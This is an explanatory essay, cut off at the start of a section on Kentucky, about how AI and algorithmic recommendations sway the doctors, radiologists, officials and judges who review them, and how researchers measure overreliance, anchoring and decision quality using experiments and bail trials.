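# How AI recommendations and explanations influence the people who review them

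## How does a machine's recommendation reach a reviewer, and how is its influence measured?

In hospitals, courts, banks and welfare offices, computer systems often use the facts of a case to produce a recommendation, such as a diagnosis or a proposed ruling. A doctor, judge or official reads it on a screen and makes the decision. Engineers call these programs decision support systems. Lawyers tend to speak of human oversight, because legislators want the person to catch the machine's mistakes.

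The *reviewer* is the person with the authority to decide the case after seeing the machine's output. The *recommendation* is the decision the machine proposes, with or without reasons. An *explanation* is anything on the screen that supports the recommendation, such as highlighted features of the case, similar past cases, a rule or written reasons. A *narrative explanation* is one that a system, nowadays usually a language model, writes in prose.

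An official's signature on a decision doesn't show that the official made it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both programs with hand-written rules and programs that learn from data. The EDPS argues that a process is effectively automated if an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It therefore wants organisations whose officials rely heavily on recommendations to design their safeguards as if the system were deciding alone.

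### An invented claim

In an invented example, a benefits office refuses claims under section 12 of a benefits law if they arrive more than 30 days after the claimant's job ended. A claimant files on day 41, after three weeks in hospital, and a benefits officer has to decide the claim. The office's software has two parts. A rule component compares the dates with section 12 and returns "refuse, section 12". A model trained on past rulings returns "allow, 0.82", where 0.82 is the estimated probability that an officer would allow a claim like this one.

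Without the 21 days in hospital, the claim would have arrived on day 20, well inside the limit. Perhaps officers reasoned that way in similar cases and the model learned the pattern. Its output includes no reason, so the officer can only guess why it made the recommendation.

The first output rests on a *cited rule*, a written provision that the system names and applies to the case. The second is a *learned judgment*, which comes from a model trained on past cases or human ratings, not from a written rule. Because the two outputs support different decisions, this is a *conflict case*.

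The office still has to choose what the officer sees. It could show the refusal alone, the approval alone, or both, with or without reasons. In a *decide-first procedure*, it would withhold all of this until the officer has recorded a decision. An *evidence-only display* would list the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. The underlying evidence should be on the screen too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible and timely from whether the person notices them. A hospital letter three clicks deep in the file isn't accessible enough, even if the officer is alert. The EDPS would have a welfare system alert its operator when a case doesn't fit the predefined criteria, for instance when income records conflict with declared income. By the same logic, the software here should at least show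 the officer that its two parts disagree.

### Relying too much and too little

*Overreliance* is following a recommendation when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one when it is right. Both terms describe behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates overreliance from trust because people also follow systems to save time or reduce their workload. An overworked officer, for example, may follow software they don't much trust.

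*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking the case oneself. In their review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. An officer who refuses a claim because the system recommends refusal, without opening the hospital letter, risks an error of commission. An officer who pays a fraudulent claim because no warning appeared commits an error of omission.

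*Anchoring* is the pull of a previously seen value or answer on a person's final judgment. It can affect even a reviewer who reads the whole file carefully, which makes it harder to forbid than laziness. The anchor can also be a person's own first estimate. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists sticking too closely to that estimate among the explanations for why people make too little use of advice.

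These tendencies don't always lead to errors. An officer who never opens a file shows automation bias every day, but overrelies only when the recommendation is wrong. Efforts to reduce automation bias can also go too far. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, names automation bias as something that overseers should be aware of. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that focusing on this bias alone may give providers an incentive to design systems whose reviewers correct too much. In the benefits office, that would mean officers overturning sound approvals as well as unsound refusals.

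### Why agreement proves little

Suppose the office finds that its officers follow the recommendation in 92% of cases. The rate alone doesn't show whether the officers are rubber-stamping the recommendations or the software is good.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and sorted the possible outcomes by whether the person's first decision, the machine's advice, and the person's final decision were each right. On a yes/no question, the final decision agrees with the machine's advice in four of the eight combinations.

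| First decision | Recommendation | Final decision | Visible effect of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | none |
| wrong | right | right | an error corrected |
| right | wrong | wrong | an error introduced |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | none, and the error stands |

An agreement rate combines all four. The *switch fraction*, the share of cases in which people change their first decision after seeing the advice, is a better measure, but it still combines the second and third rows.

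Researchers disagree about how to classify the last row. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, it counts as overreliance because the person followed wrong advice. A newer approach excludes it because the person would have made the same mistake unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the newer approach, on the grounds that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first decision already matches the advice.

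The choice of count can greatly change the reported rate of overreliance, even when both figures are correct. Suppose the recommendation is wrong on 100 claims. Officers working alone make the same error on 30 of them. After seeing the recommendation, they keep those 30 errors and add 15 new ones. The traditional count measures how often officers are wrong when the recommendation is wrong, so it puts overreliance at 45%. The narrower count measures how often the recommendation turned a right decision into a wrong one, which happened in 15 of 70 cases, or 21%.

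The newer approach uses two measures. When a person's first decision is right and the advice is wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps that decision, here 55 of 70, or 79%. When the first decision is wrong and the advice is right, *relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches. An officer who does well on both can tell good advice from bad, whereas one who never changes a ruling scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

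All of this requires a recorded first decision, and that creates a difficulty which I think the literature treats too lightly.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, people decided, saw the advice and then decided again. This is the usual way to measure influence, but deciding first may itself change how much the advice influences people, and in most offices the recommendation is on the screen from the start. The alternative is to show the recommendation to a random subset of reviewers and compare their rulings with those of the rest. This design is closer to ordinary work, but it measures an average effect and can't identify which individual rulings the recommendation changed.

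Small design choices also matter. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) first tested a yes/no task on ten students, none of whom changed a decision that the advice had confirmed. The main experiment therefore showed advice only when it contradicted the participant. This saved time, but participants learned that any advice meant disagreement.

### Weight of advice

Yes/no rulings hide small movements. An officer may go from nearly certain to barely convinced and still refuse the claim. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves:

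weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an officer estimates a claimant's lost earnings at 40 euros a day, the software shows 60, and the officer settles on 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the officer had kept to 40 and 1 if the officer had moved to 60.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of advice of 0.39. The datasets are not specific to machine advice, but they show that people in these tasks usually take too little advice, since averaging two independent and equally good estimates, a weight of 0.5, tends to cancel some of the error in each. The mean was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

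The weight a person gives to advice also implies how good they think the adviser is. If they combine the two estimates in proportion to their precision, a weight of *w* means they treat the advice as *w* / (1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) sets out. At a weight of 0.5, they treat the two as equally precise, and at 0.39 they treat the advice as about 0.64 times as precise. Because 0.5 is too low for an excellent system and too high for a poor one, the weight alone isn't enough to identify overreliance.

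The mean weight can also misrepresent how a person uses advice. Someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever having compromised, as Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) explain in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. In their study, 89 participants estimated the proportions of two colours on a screen with a machine's help, and simple averaging fitted their behaviour best. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and also found that compromise was the most common response, though in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

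The formula can give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 59 and advice of 60, a final answer of 62 gives a weight of 3, and a final answer of 57 gives −2. Researchers commonly set negative values to zero. Bailey and colleagues note that this keeps the average positive and biases results towards finding that people take advice.

### Sensitivity and criterion

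For yes/no rulings, signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a reviewer distinguishes the two kinds of case and how much evidence the reviewer requires before ruling yes. An error rate combines the two. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception, such as how people hear faint tones.

Call a claim that the office ought to refuse a signal. Refusing such a claim is a hit, and refusing a claim that the office ought to allow is a false alarm. The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.20) is −0.84. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

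sensitivity d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

criterion c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A d' of 0 means the officer can't tell the two kinds of claim apart. A negative c means the officer leans towards "yes", which here is refusal.

Suppose officers working alone refuse 80% of the claims they should refuse and 20% of those they should allow. Then d' is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and c is 0. After the office installs software, the rates rise to 88% and 31%. Now d' is 1.18 + 0.50, or about 1.67, and c is about −0.34. The officers are no better at telling claims apart, but they refuse on less evidence. With 100 claims of each kind, correct rulings fall from 160 to 157, which an auditor might well ignore, but 11 more people lose benefits they were entitled to. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) report that recommendations lowered the evidence threshold in this way while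 accuracy stayed the same.

Stanislaw and Todorov cite an older example from research on juries, in which the judge's definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

Lowering the criterion can be the right response to a recommendation. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best reviewer uses two criteria, a lower one when the system signals "yes" and a higher one when it doesn't. For example, suppose that half of all claims deserve refusal and that both kinds of error are equally serious. Working alone, the officer with a d' of 1.68 does best with c at 0 and is right 80% of the time. If the officer also uses software that is equally accurate and errs independently, a "refuse" recommendation raises the odds that refusal is correct from 1:1 to 4:1,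 and the best criterion falls to about −0.82. With an "allow" recommendation, the best criterion rises to about +0.82. An officer who adjusted in this way would be right about 86% of the time. Over the whole caseload, the two shifts would cancel, so c would stay at 0, while d' would rise to about 2.2. A lower criterion across all claims, with no gain in d', is much harder to justify.

Researchers can also treat a faulty recommendation as the signal, much as *Keeping an Eye on AI* does with problematic system behaviour. A hit is then an override of a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm is an override of a right one. The rise in hits from 80% to 88% and in false alarms from 20% to 31% then means that overreliance falls from 20% to 12% and underreliance rises from 20% to 31%. A warning label that made officers more suspicious of every recommendation could have this effect, and it would look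 like a success in a study that reported only overreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance but only 8 measured underreliance.

The measure d' is independent of the criterion only if the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of case, and yes/no rulings alone can't confirm that it does. Small experiments can also produce a hit rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of cases of each kind.

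### When two sources disagree

Average accuracy over a whole caseload is a poor guide to accuracy in cases where the rule component and the model disagree. Suppose that each is right 90% of the time on a yes/no question, and that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. Each is right in half of those cases, so neither answer deserves more than 50% confidence when they disagree. When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time.

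If one source is better, it keeps an advantage, though a smaller one than its record suggests. Write *a* and *b* for the two accuracies. The first source is right in this share of the disagreements:

a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

If one source is 95% accurate and the other is 85% accurate, they disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the more accurate source is right in 77% of those. Its error rate is therefore 5% overall but 23% when the two disagree.

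Independence is a strong assumption, because both sources may read the same mistyped date. If their errors overlap so much that they disagree in only 12% of cases, the source that is 95% accurate is right in 92% of those disagreements. When the two sources are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disagreements, however much their errors overlap.

The same arithmetic shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's skill. Suppose two sources are each right on 90% of 1,000 claims and conflict on 180 of them. An officer who accepts every agreed recommendation and tosses a coin over the conflicts gets 900 claims right on average. An officer who instead resolves 70% of the conflicts correctly gets 936, so a large difference in skill changes overall accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. Some researchers therefore report accuracy only for cases in which the person at first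 disagreed with the machine, as in five of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. When the two sources are a rule and a model, the equivalent measure is accuracy on the cases where they conflict.

The calculation presupposes an outside standard for a right ruling, such as an appeal tribunal's decision. The model's 0.82 describes what officers did in the past, and even as a forecast of their decisions it may be wrong in a conflict case. Suppose 100 past claims all scored 0.82. Ninety arrived on time, and officers allowed 80 of them. Ten arrived late, and officers allowed 2. The score matches the approval rate for all 100 claims, but the rate for late claims was only 20%.

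## Does seeing the recommendation pull reviewers towards it?

In experiments with laypeople and with experts, people who see a recommendation usually end up closer to it than they would have otherwise. Researchers disagree about whether this is a bias, because moving towards good advice is sensible.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Before a laboratory tests a tumour sample for mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of its cells are tumour cells. If the percentage is too low, the test can miss a mutation. Pathologists usually estimate by eye because counting takes too long, and they often disagree. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used this task to measure how much seeing an AI's estimate shifts a pathologist's own.

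The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff. Fifteen of them had more than 15 years of experience. Each participant first estimated the percentage in 20 images alone. After a two-week break, they estimated the same images again with a model's estimate on the screen. The screen also marked the cells that the model had detected and showed prototype images as a form of explanation. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a working model that made its own errors. It was very accurate on about half of the images and often well off on the rest.

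Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The mean for this variant of the weight of advice was 0.51, higher than the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across advice experiments in general, but the variant ignores the direction of movement. If an expert's first estimate is 40, the model's estimate is 60 and the expert's final estimate is 30, the ordinary weight of advice is −0.5 and the variant gives 0.25. Experts who look at an image again two weeks later will give a somewhat different answer anyway, and the variant counts all of that drift as reliance. A regression that predicted the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the model's estimate is less affected by this problem, and it gave them weights of 0.55 and 0.44 respectively. No group repeated the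 task without the model, so the size of the drift is unknown.

The model's estimates made the experts more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of 560 assisted readings, experts switched to the model's side of the 25% line, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. These switches introduced more errors (38) than they corrected (29). Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%. The rate would be higher if it counted only readings in which the expert was right at first and the model was wrong.

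Mean reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Each condition had 19 overturned right answers. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but 19 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

More experienced participants relied on the model less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. It also fell by 0.03 for each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, though this result was at the edge of statistical significance. Reliance was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence in the assisted estimate. Participants rated that confidence when they submitted the estimate, so agreeing with the model may have made them more confident, and the result doesn't show that confidence makes people rely on a machine.

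### Earlier experiments on time and wrong advice

Psychologists had already argued that people under time pressure adjust too little from an anchor. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested this with a machine's recommendations. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student and a model's bare prediction of "pass" or "fail". To induce anchoring, they told the workers the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases on which it was. Its actual accuracy on the test data was 66.5%. They also reversed a correct prediction in eight of the 36 test cases, choosing cases the workers knew enough to get right.

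The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. On the reversed predictions, they disagreed with the model 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that people start from the recommendation and need time to move away from it. They estimated that disagreement rose by about one percentage point per extra second, but the evidence for this trend is weak because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8.

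Their second experiment, with 479 workers, is more informative because one randomly chosen group never saw the recommendations. The model used only seven of the ten facts that the workers saw. On cases where the model was wrong and had low confidence, workers on their own were right 61.8% of the time. Workers who saw the wrong prediction and had the same 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time. Another group, who also learned that the model's confidence was low, were right 43.8% of the time. Over all cases, though, every group was right about 61% or 62% of the time, because the workers who saw predictions did enough better when the model was right to offset their losses when it was wrong.

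AI recommendations can sway experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
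|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns come from different mammograms, so part of each gap could reflect difficulty, but only a very large difference in difficulty could explain a gap of 60 points. Experience partly protected reviewers against wrong suggestions and made little difference when the suggestion was right.

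A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, also found that false alarms swayed inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 19 of 30. Judging by these figures, each group had only three readers, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could account for much of the difference.

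An AI's failure to flag a problem can influence reviewers as much as a wrong flag. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme as they judged 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% alone and 39% with the AI. With the AI, they also fixed their eyes on slightly fewer points per second in these cases.

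The AI's false alarms had no such effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from a radiology news site, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when working alone. With three false AI marks on the screen, only two did. The AI displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so readers had reason to give little weight to a single mark and considerable weight to an image with none. Alternatively, readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would have made them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Signal detection theory calls this a shift in criterion, and it would not require any special pull from the AI's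 errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that studies of this kind don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. These studies also contain far more machine errors than ordinary work does. In a Swedish screening trial that the review covers, detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women when readers had AI support. Readers can do worse on the cancers that a system misses and still find more cancers in total.

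### Is following advice a bias?

The economist's objection is that it isn't irrational to follow advice you have reason to trust, even when the advice turns out to be wrong. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) raises this objection against Rastogi and colleagues, who told workers that the model was 85% accurate and then gave them practice cases that supported that figure. Workers who believed it were using the information they had. To match the unaided group on the cases the model got wrong, they would have had to ignore the model on exactly those cases, without knowing which they were.

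A calculation supports Collins. Unaided workers in the second experiment were right 62% of the time. If the model had been right 85% of the time, and its errors had been independent of the workers', it would have been right in 78% of the cases where it and a worker disagreed. A worker with no special reason to doubt the model should then have accepted its answer. At its true accuracy of about 60%, the model would have been right in only 48% of those cases. On this reading, the workers' mistake was to believe what the experimenters told them about the model's accuracy.

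Collins also points out that disagreement with the model is a poor measure of adjustment, because two different ways of reasoning can produce the same clicks. A worker may start from the model's answer and reason away from it, as the theory of anchoring says, or may accept the answer unless something in the case looks clearly wrong. In the second experiment, whatever made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones.

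The effect of time doesn't settle the dispute either. Someone who has had ten seconds with a file knows less about it than someone who has had 25, and should lean more on advice. The pathology results allow a rough check. Under time pressure, the experts' unaided error rose from 13.55 to 15.29 points. If precision is the inverse of the squared error, their own estimates became about 21% less precise, so the model's estimates became about 1.27 times as precise relative to theirs. An expert who gave the model a weight of 0.48 without the countdown should then give it

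(0.48 / 0.52) × 1.27 = 1.17, and 1.17 / (1 + 1.17) = 0.54

with it. This is the weight that Rosbach and colleagues observed. So close a match is partly luck, since mean error is a crude stand-in for precision and their measure of reliance has its own faults. Still, the shift they describe as stronger anchoring is about what a sensible expert would have done. Similar reasoning could explain why experienced readers rely less on the machine, if their own estimates are better.

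The mean weight of 0.51 also doesn't show that the pathologists relied on the model too much. The model was closer to the truth than the expert in 297 (56%) of the 531 readings where the two were not equally close. When two sources are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, each should get about half the weight.

The dispute matters to an office that uses such a system because the remedies differ. If officers follow bad recommendations because they overestimate the system's accuracy, telling them the real figure should help. If seeing the number on the screen shifts their judgment regardless of how accurate they think it is, telling them the real figure won't be enough.

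### How to tell anchoring from good sense

The cleanest way to test whether seeing a number pulls people's answers towards it is to show them a random one. Collins recalls the best-known such test, in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants watched the spin and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. Rational updating cannot explain this 20-point gap, because the spin carried no information about Africa.

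A test for anchoring only works if participants know that the number they see is meaningless. If researchers generate recommendations at random and present them as the work of a good model, people who follow them are misinformed, and the experiment has the same flaw as the one Collins criticises. A better experiment would show reviewers a recommendation, tell them that it belongs to a different case, and count any remaining pull towards it as anchoring.

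Experiments that give reviewers deliberately wrong advice can measure how much damage a machine's errors do, if a comparison group works without advice. An office needs to know this whether or not its officers are rational. Such experiments can reveal a bias only if reviewers also know how often the machine is wrong. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so they had some reason to trust the next one.

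The third design compares people with a *Bayesian benchmark*: the judgment of an ideal reasoner who has the same information and combines it by the rules of probability. For a yes/no question, a simple form of the comparison is

final odds = (own odds)^d × (evidence ratio)^b

The evidence ratio is how many times more likely the machine's output is when the answer is yes than when it is no. An ideal reasoner with independent evidence has b = d = 1. If b is greater than d, the person gives the machine too much weight relative to their own judgment, and if b is less than d, they give it too little. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring in nearly the same way, as an exponent above 1 on the recommendation, but they used the rate of agreement as a substitute for estimating that exponent.

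### Radiologists who give the machine too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) estimated this pull. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients and stated the probability of each abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw a model's probabilities, which came without explanations, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the model didn't use. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without the model's output, usually at least two weeks apart. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

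By that standard, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the model's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

In the best-fitting version of the formula, b, the exponent on the model's evidence, was 0.26, and d, the exponent on the radiologist's own odds, was 0.88. The radiologists moved towards the model but gave it much too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the model's output has an evidence ratio of 4. If the two sources are independent, the odds should rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. With the estimated exponents, the radiologist reports about 30%.

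If that were their only mistake, the model's output would still have helped, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough changes a decision only when an ideal reasoner would change it too. But the radiologists also mistakenly treated the model's output as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same X-ray. Suppose the radiologist at 20% has already considered a shadow on the X-ray, and the model's output is based only on that shadow. The output then adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 20%. Moving to 30%, which fell 20 points short in the earlier example, now overshoots by 10 points.

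This mistake does the most damage when the model's prediction is uncertain. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients and the model gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that figure is a reason for more suspicion. But a radiologist who already estimates 50% because of a visible shadow may need to lower that estimate, since the model would normally give a higher figure if the shadow meant disease. When the model's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' average estimates rose after they saw it, although they should have fallen according to the benchmark. Accuracy got worse over the middle of the model's range and better when the model confidently predicted no abnormality, and the two effects cancelled out.

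Agarwal and colleagues didn't register in advance how they would choose between versions of the formula, but b is well below d in all three versions they compare, ranging from 0.25 to 0.53. Results also varied a lot between radiologists, and 48% did improve with the model's help. Those with a more accurate idea of their own skill gained more, while experience and unaided accuracy were poor predictors of who would benefit.

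These results are consistent with the mammography experiments. Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happens when the machine is wrong, and in those cases giving its advice any weight does harm. The radiologists in the X-ray study could give the model too little weight over the whole caseload and still make mistakes on particular patients by following it. Telling these radiologists to be more sceptical would reduce the harm from uncertain predictions, but they would lose even more of the benefit of the confident ones. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the model's predictions with their own judgement properly, most cases should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output.

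In the benefits office, the officer and the software can rely on almost the same evidence. An officer who has compared the claimant's dates with section 12 learns almost nothing from a rule component that has made the same comparison and returned "refuse". If the officer becomes more confident in the refusal because of that output, they have counted the same two dates twice.

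## What happens when judges and caseworkers are given recommendations?

Judges and caseworkers decide real cases and may be held responsible for their mistakes, whereas no patient's treatment depended on the answers in the experiments on mammograms and tumour cells. Most of the field evidence comes from American courts, which use risk scores to help decide who stays in jail before trial and how long sentences should be.

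### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

When the police arrest someone in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner acting as judge sets the terms of release before trial. The judge can choose a *signature bond*, under which the person pays nothing, or *cash bail*, which the person must deposit with the court before leaving jail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomised whether the judge saw a recommendation for one or the other.

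The recommendation came from the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that uses age, the current charge and criminal history. It scores the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and it flags a raised risk of violence. A fixed formula then converts the scores into a recommendation.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The table shows how often the judge set cash bail, calculated from counts in a 2024 version of the paper.

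| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge didn't see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge didn't see it and in 24.5% when the judge did, a drop of nearly a fifth. Seeing the recommendation moved the judge towards cash bail in some cases and away from it in others, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed (25% and 26%).

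In the trial's own counts, the judge agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it and about 75% of the time after seeing it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, instead gives 70% as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had seen.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found a similarly modest shift in the trial's final results. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 58% received a signature bond when the assessment was unavailable and 45% when it was available. An increase in cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference.

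### Outcomes that nobody can see

To tell whether the judge's decisions improved, researchers need to know what each person would have done after a signature bond. They can't observe that for people who were given cash bail instead. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision selects which outcomes anyone can observe. Looking only at people who received signature bonds would be misleading, because a judge who became much harsher would leave a safer group on signature bonds. The figures would look good however many harmless people had to find money for bail.

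Ben-Michael and colleagues get around the problem with the help of randomisation. Imagine two groups of 1,000 arrests, one with the recommendation and one without. Suppose that in each group 700 people would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Without the recommendation, the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of these people, and with it, to 540. Researchers can count both figures, because they can see who received a signature bond and then stayed out of trouble. The remaining 140 and 160 people faced cash bail needlessly. If the hidden total were 650 or 750, the difference would still be 20. In general,

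change in needless cash bail = −(change in correct signature bonds)

Researchers can directly observe the other kind of error, in which a judge gives a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime. They can therefore measure the change in total errors without knowing the total.

The method depends on the recommendation affecting arrested people only through the judge's decision. Griffin and colleagues mention that the prosecution and defence lawyers also had access to the assessment whenever the judge did. A defence lawyer who warned a client about a high score might have changed the client's behaviour, though probably not often. The lawyers could also have used the scores in their arguments, so the trial measured the effect of giving the assessment to the lawyers as well as the judge.

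Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in total errors, in needless cash bail or in signature bonds that ended in a new crime. They also found none when they looked separately at white and non-white people and at men and women. The judge followed the recommendation somewhat more often but made correct decisions about as often as before.

### Why following it more didn't help

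One reason is that the recommendations weren't very good. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, but its recommendations can be compared with the decisions the judge made without seeing them. In 195 of those cases, the judge chose a signature bond and the algorithm would have set cash bail. In 89, the judge set cash bail and the algorithm would have chosen a signature bond. Even if the judge was wrong to set cash bail in all 89, the algorithm would still have imposed more needless bail than the judge as long as more than 89 of the other 195 people stayed out of trouble. That is very likely, since only about a quarter of people in the whole sample committed a new crime.

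Ben-Michael and colleagues make this argument rigorous by calculating the best and worst results the algorithm could have had. Even in the best case, it would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge. They conclude that the judge alone is preferable if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new crime. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. In the same comparison, Llama 3, a language model long since surpassed by newer systems, was also harsher than the judge.

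Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the assessment changed neither crime nor missed court dates. First, it was poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. Second, bail itself may have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail.

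The second explanation also shows a weakness in how Ben-Michael and colleagues define a right decision. They count cash bail as correct if the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented the crime. They acknowledge this limit and say that a better definition would need stronger assumptions.

In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) criticise the design of a study in which only one judge took part and saw the score only in even-numbered cases. Because people like to decide consistently, a judge in that position may ignore the score throughout, or may learn its patterns and apply them to the odd-numbered cases too. Either habit would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of using the score in every case. But Raji and Liu also argue that judges may respond less as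 they see more high-risk warnings or more of the tool's mistakes, so showing the score in every case could weaken the effect as well.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation to a known score

Judges usually receive a risk score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to separate the effect of learning that a defendant is low-risk from the effect of a recommendation to release them. In Kentucky, the score and the recommendation arrived at different times, and Albright (2025) used that gap to separate their effects in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

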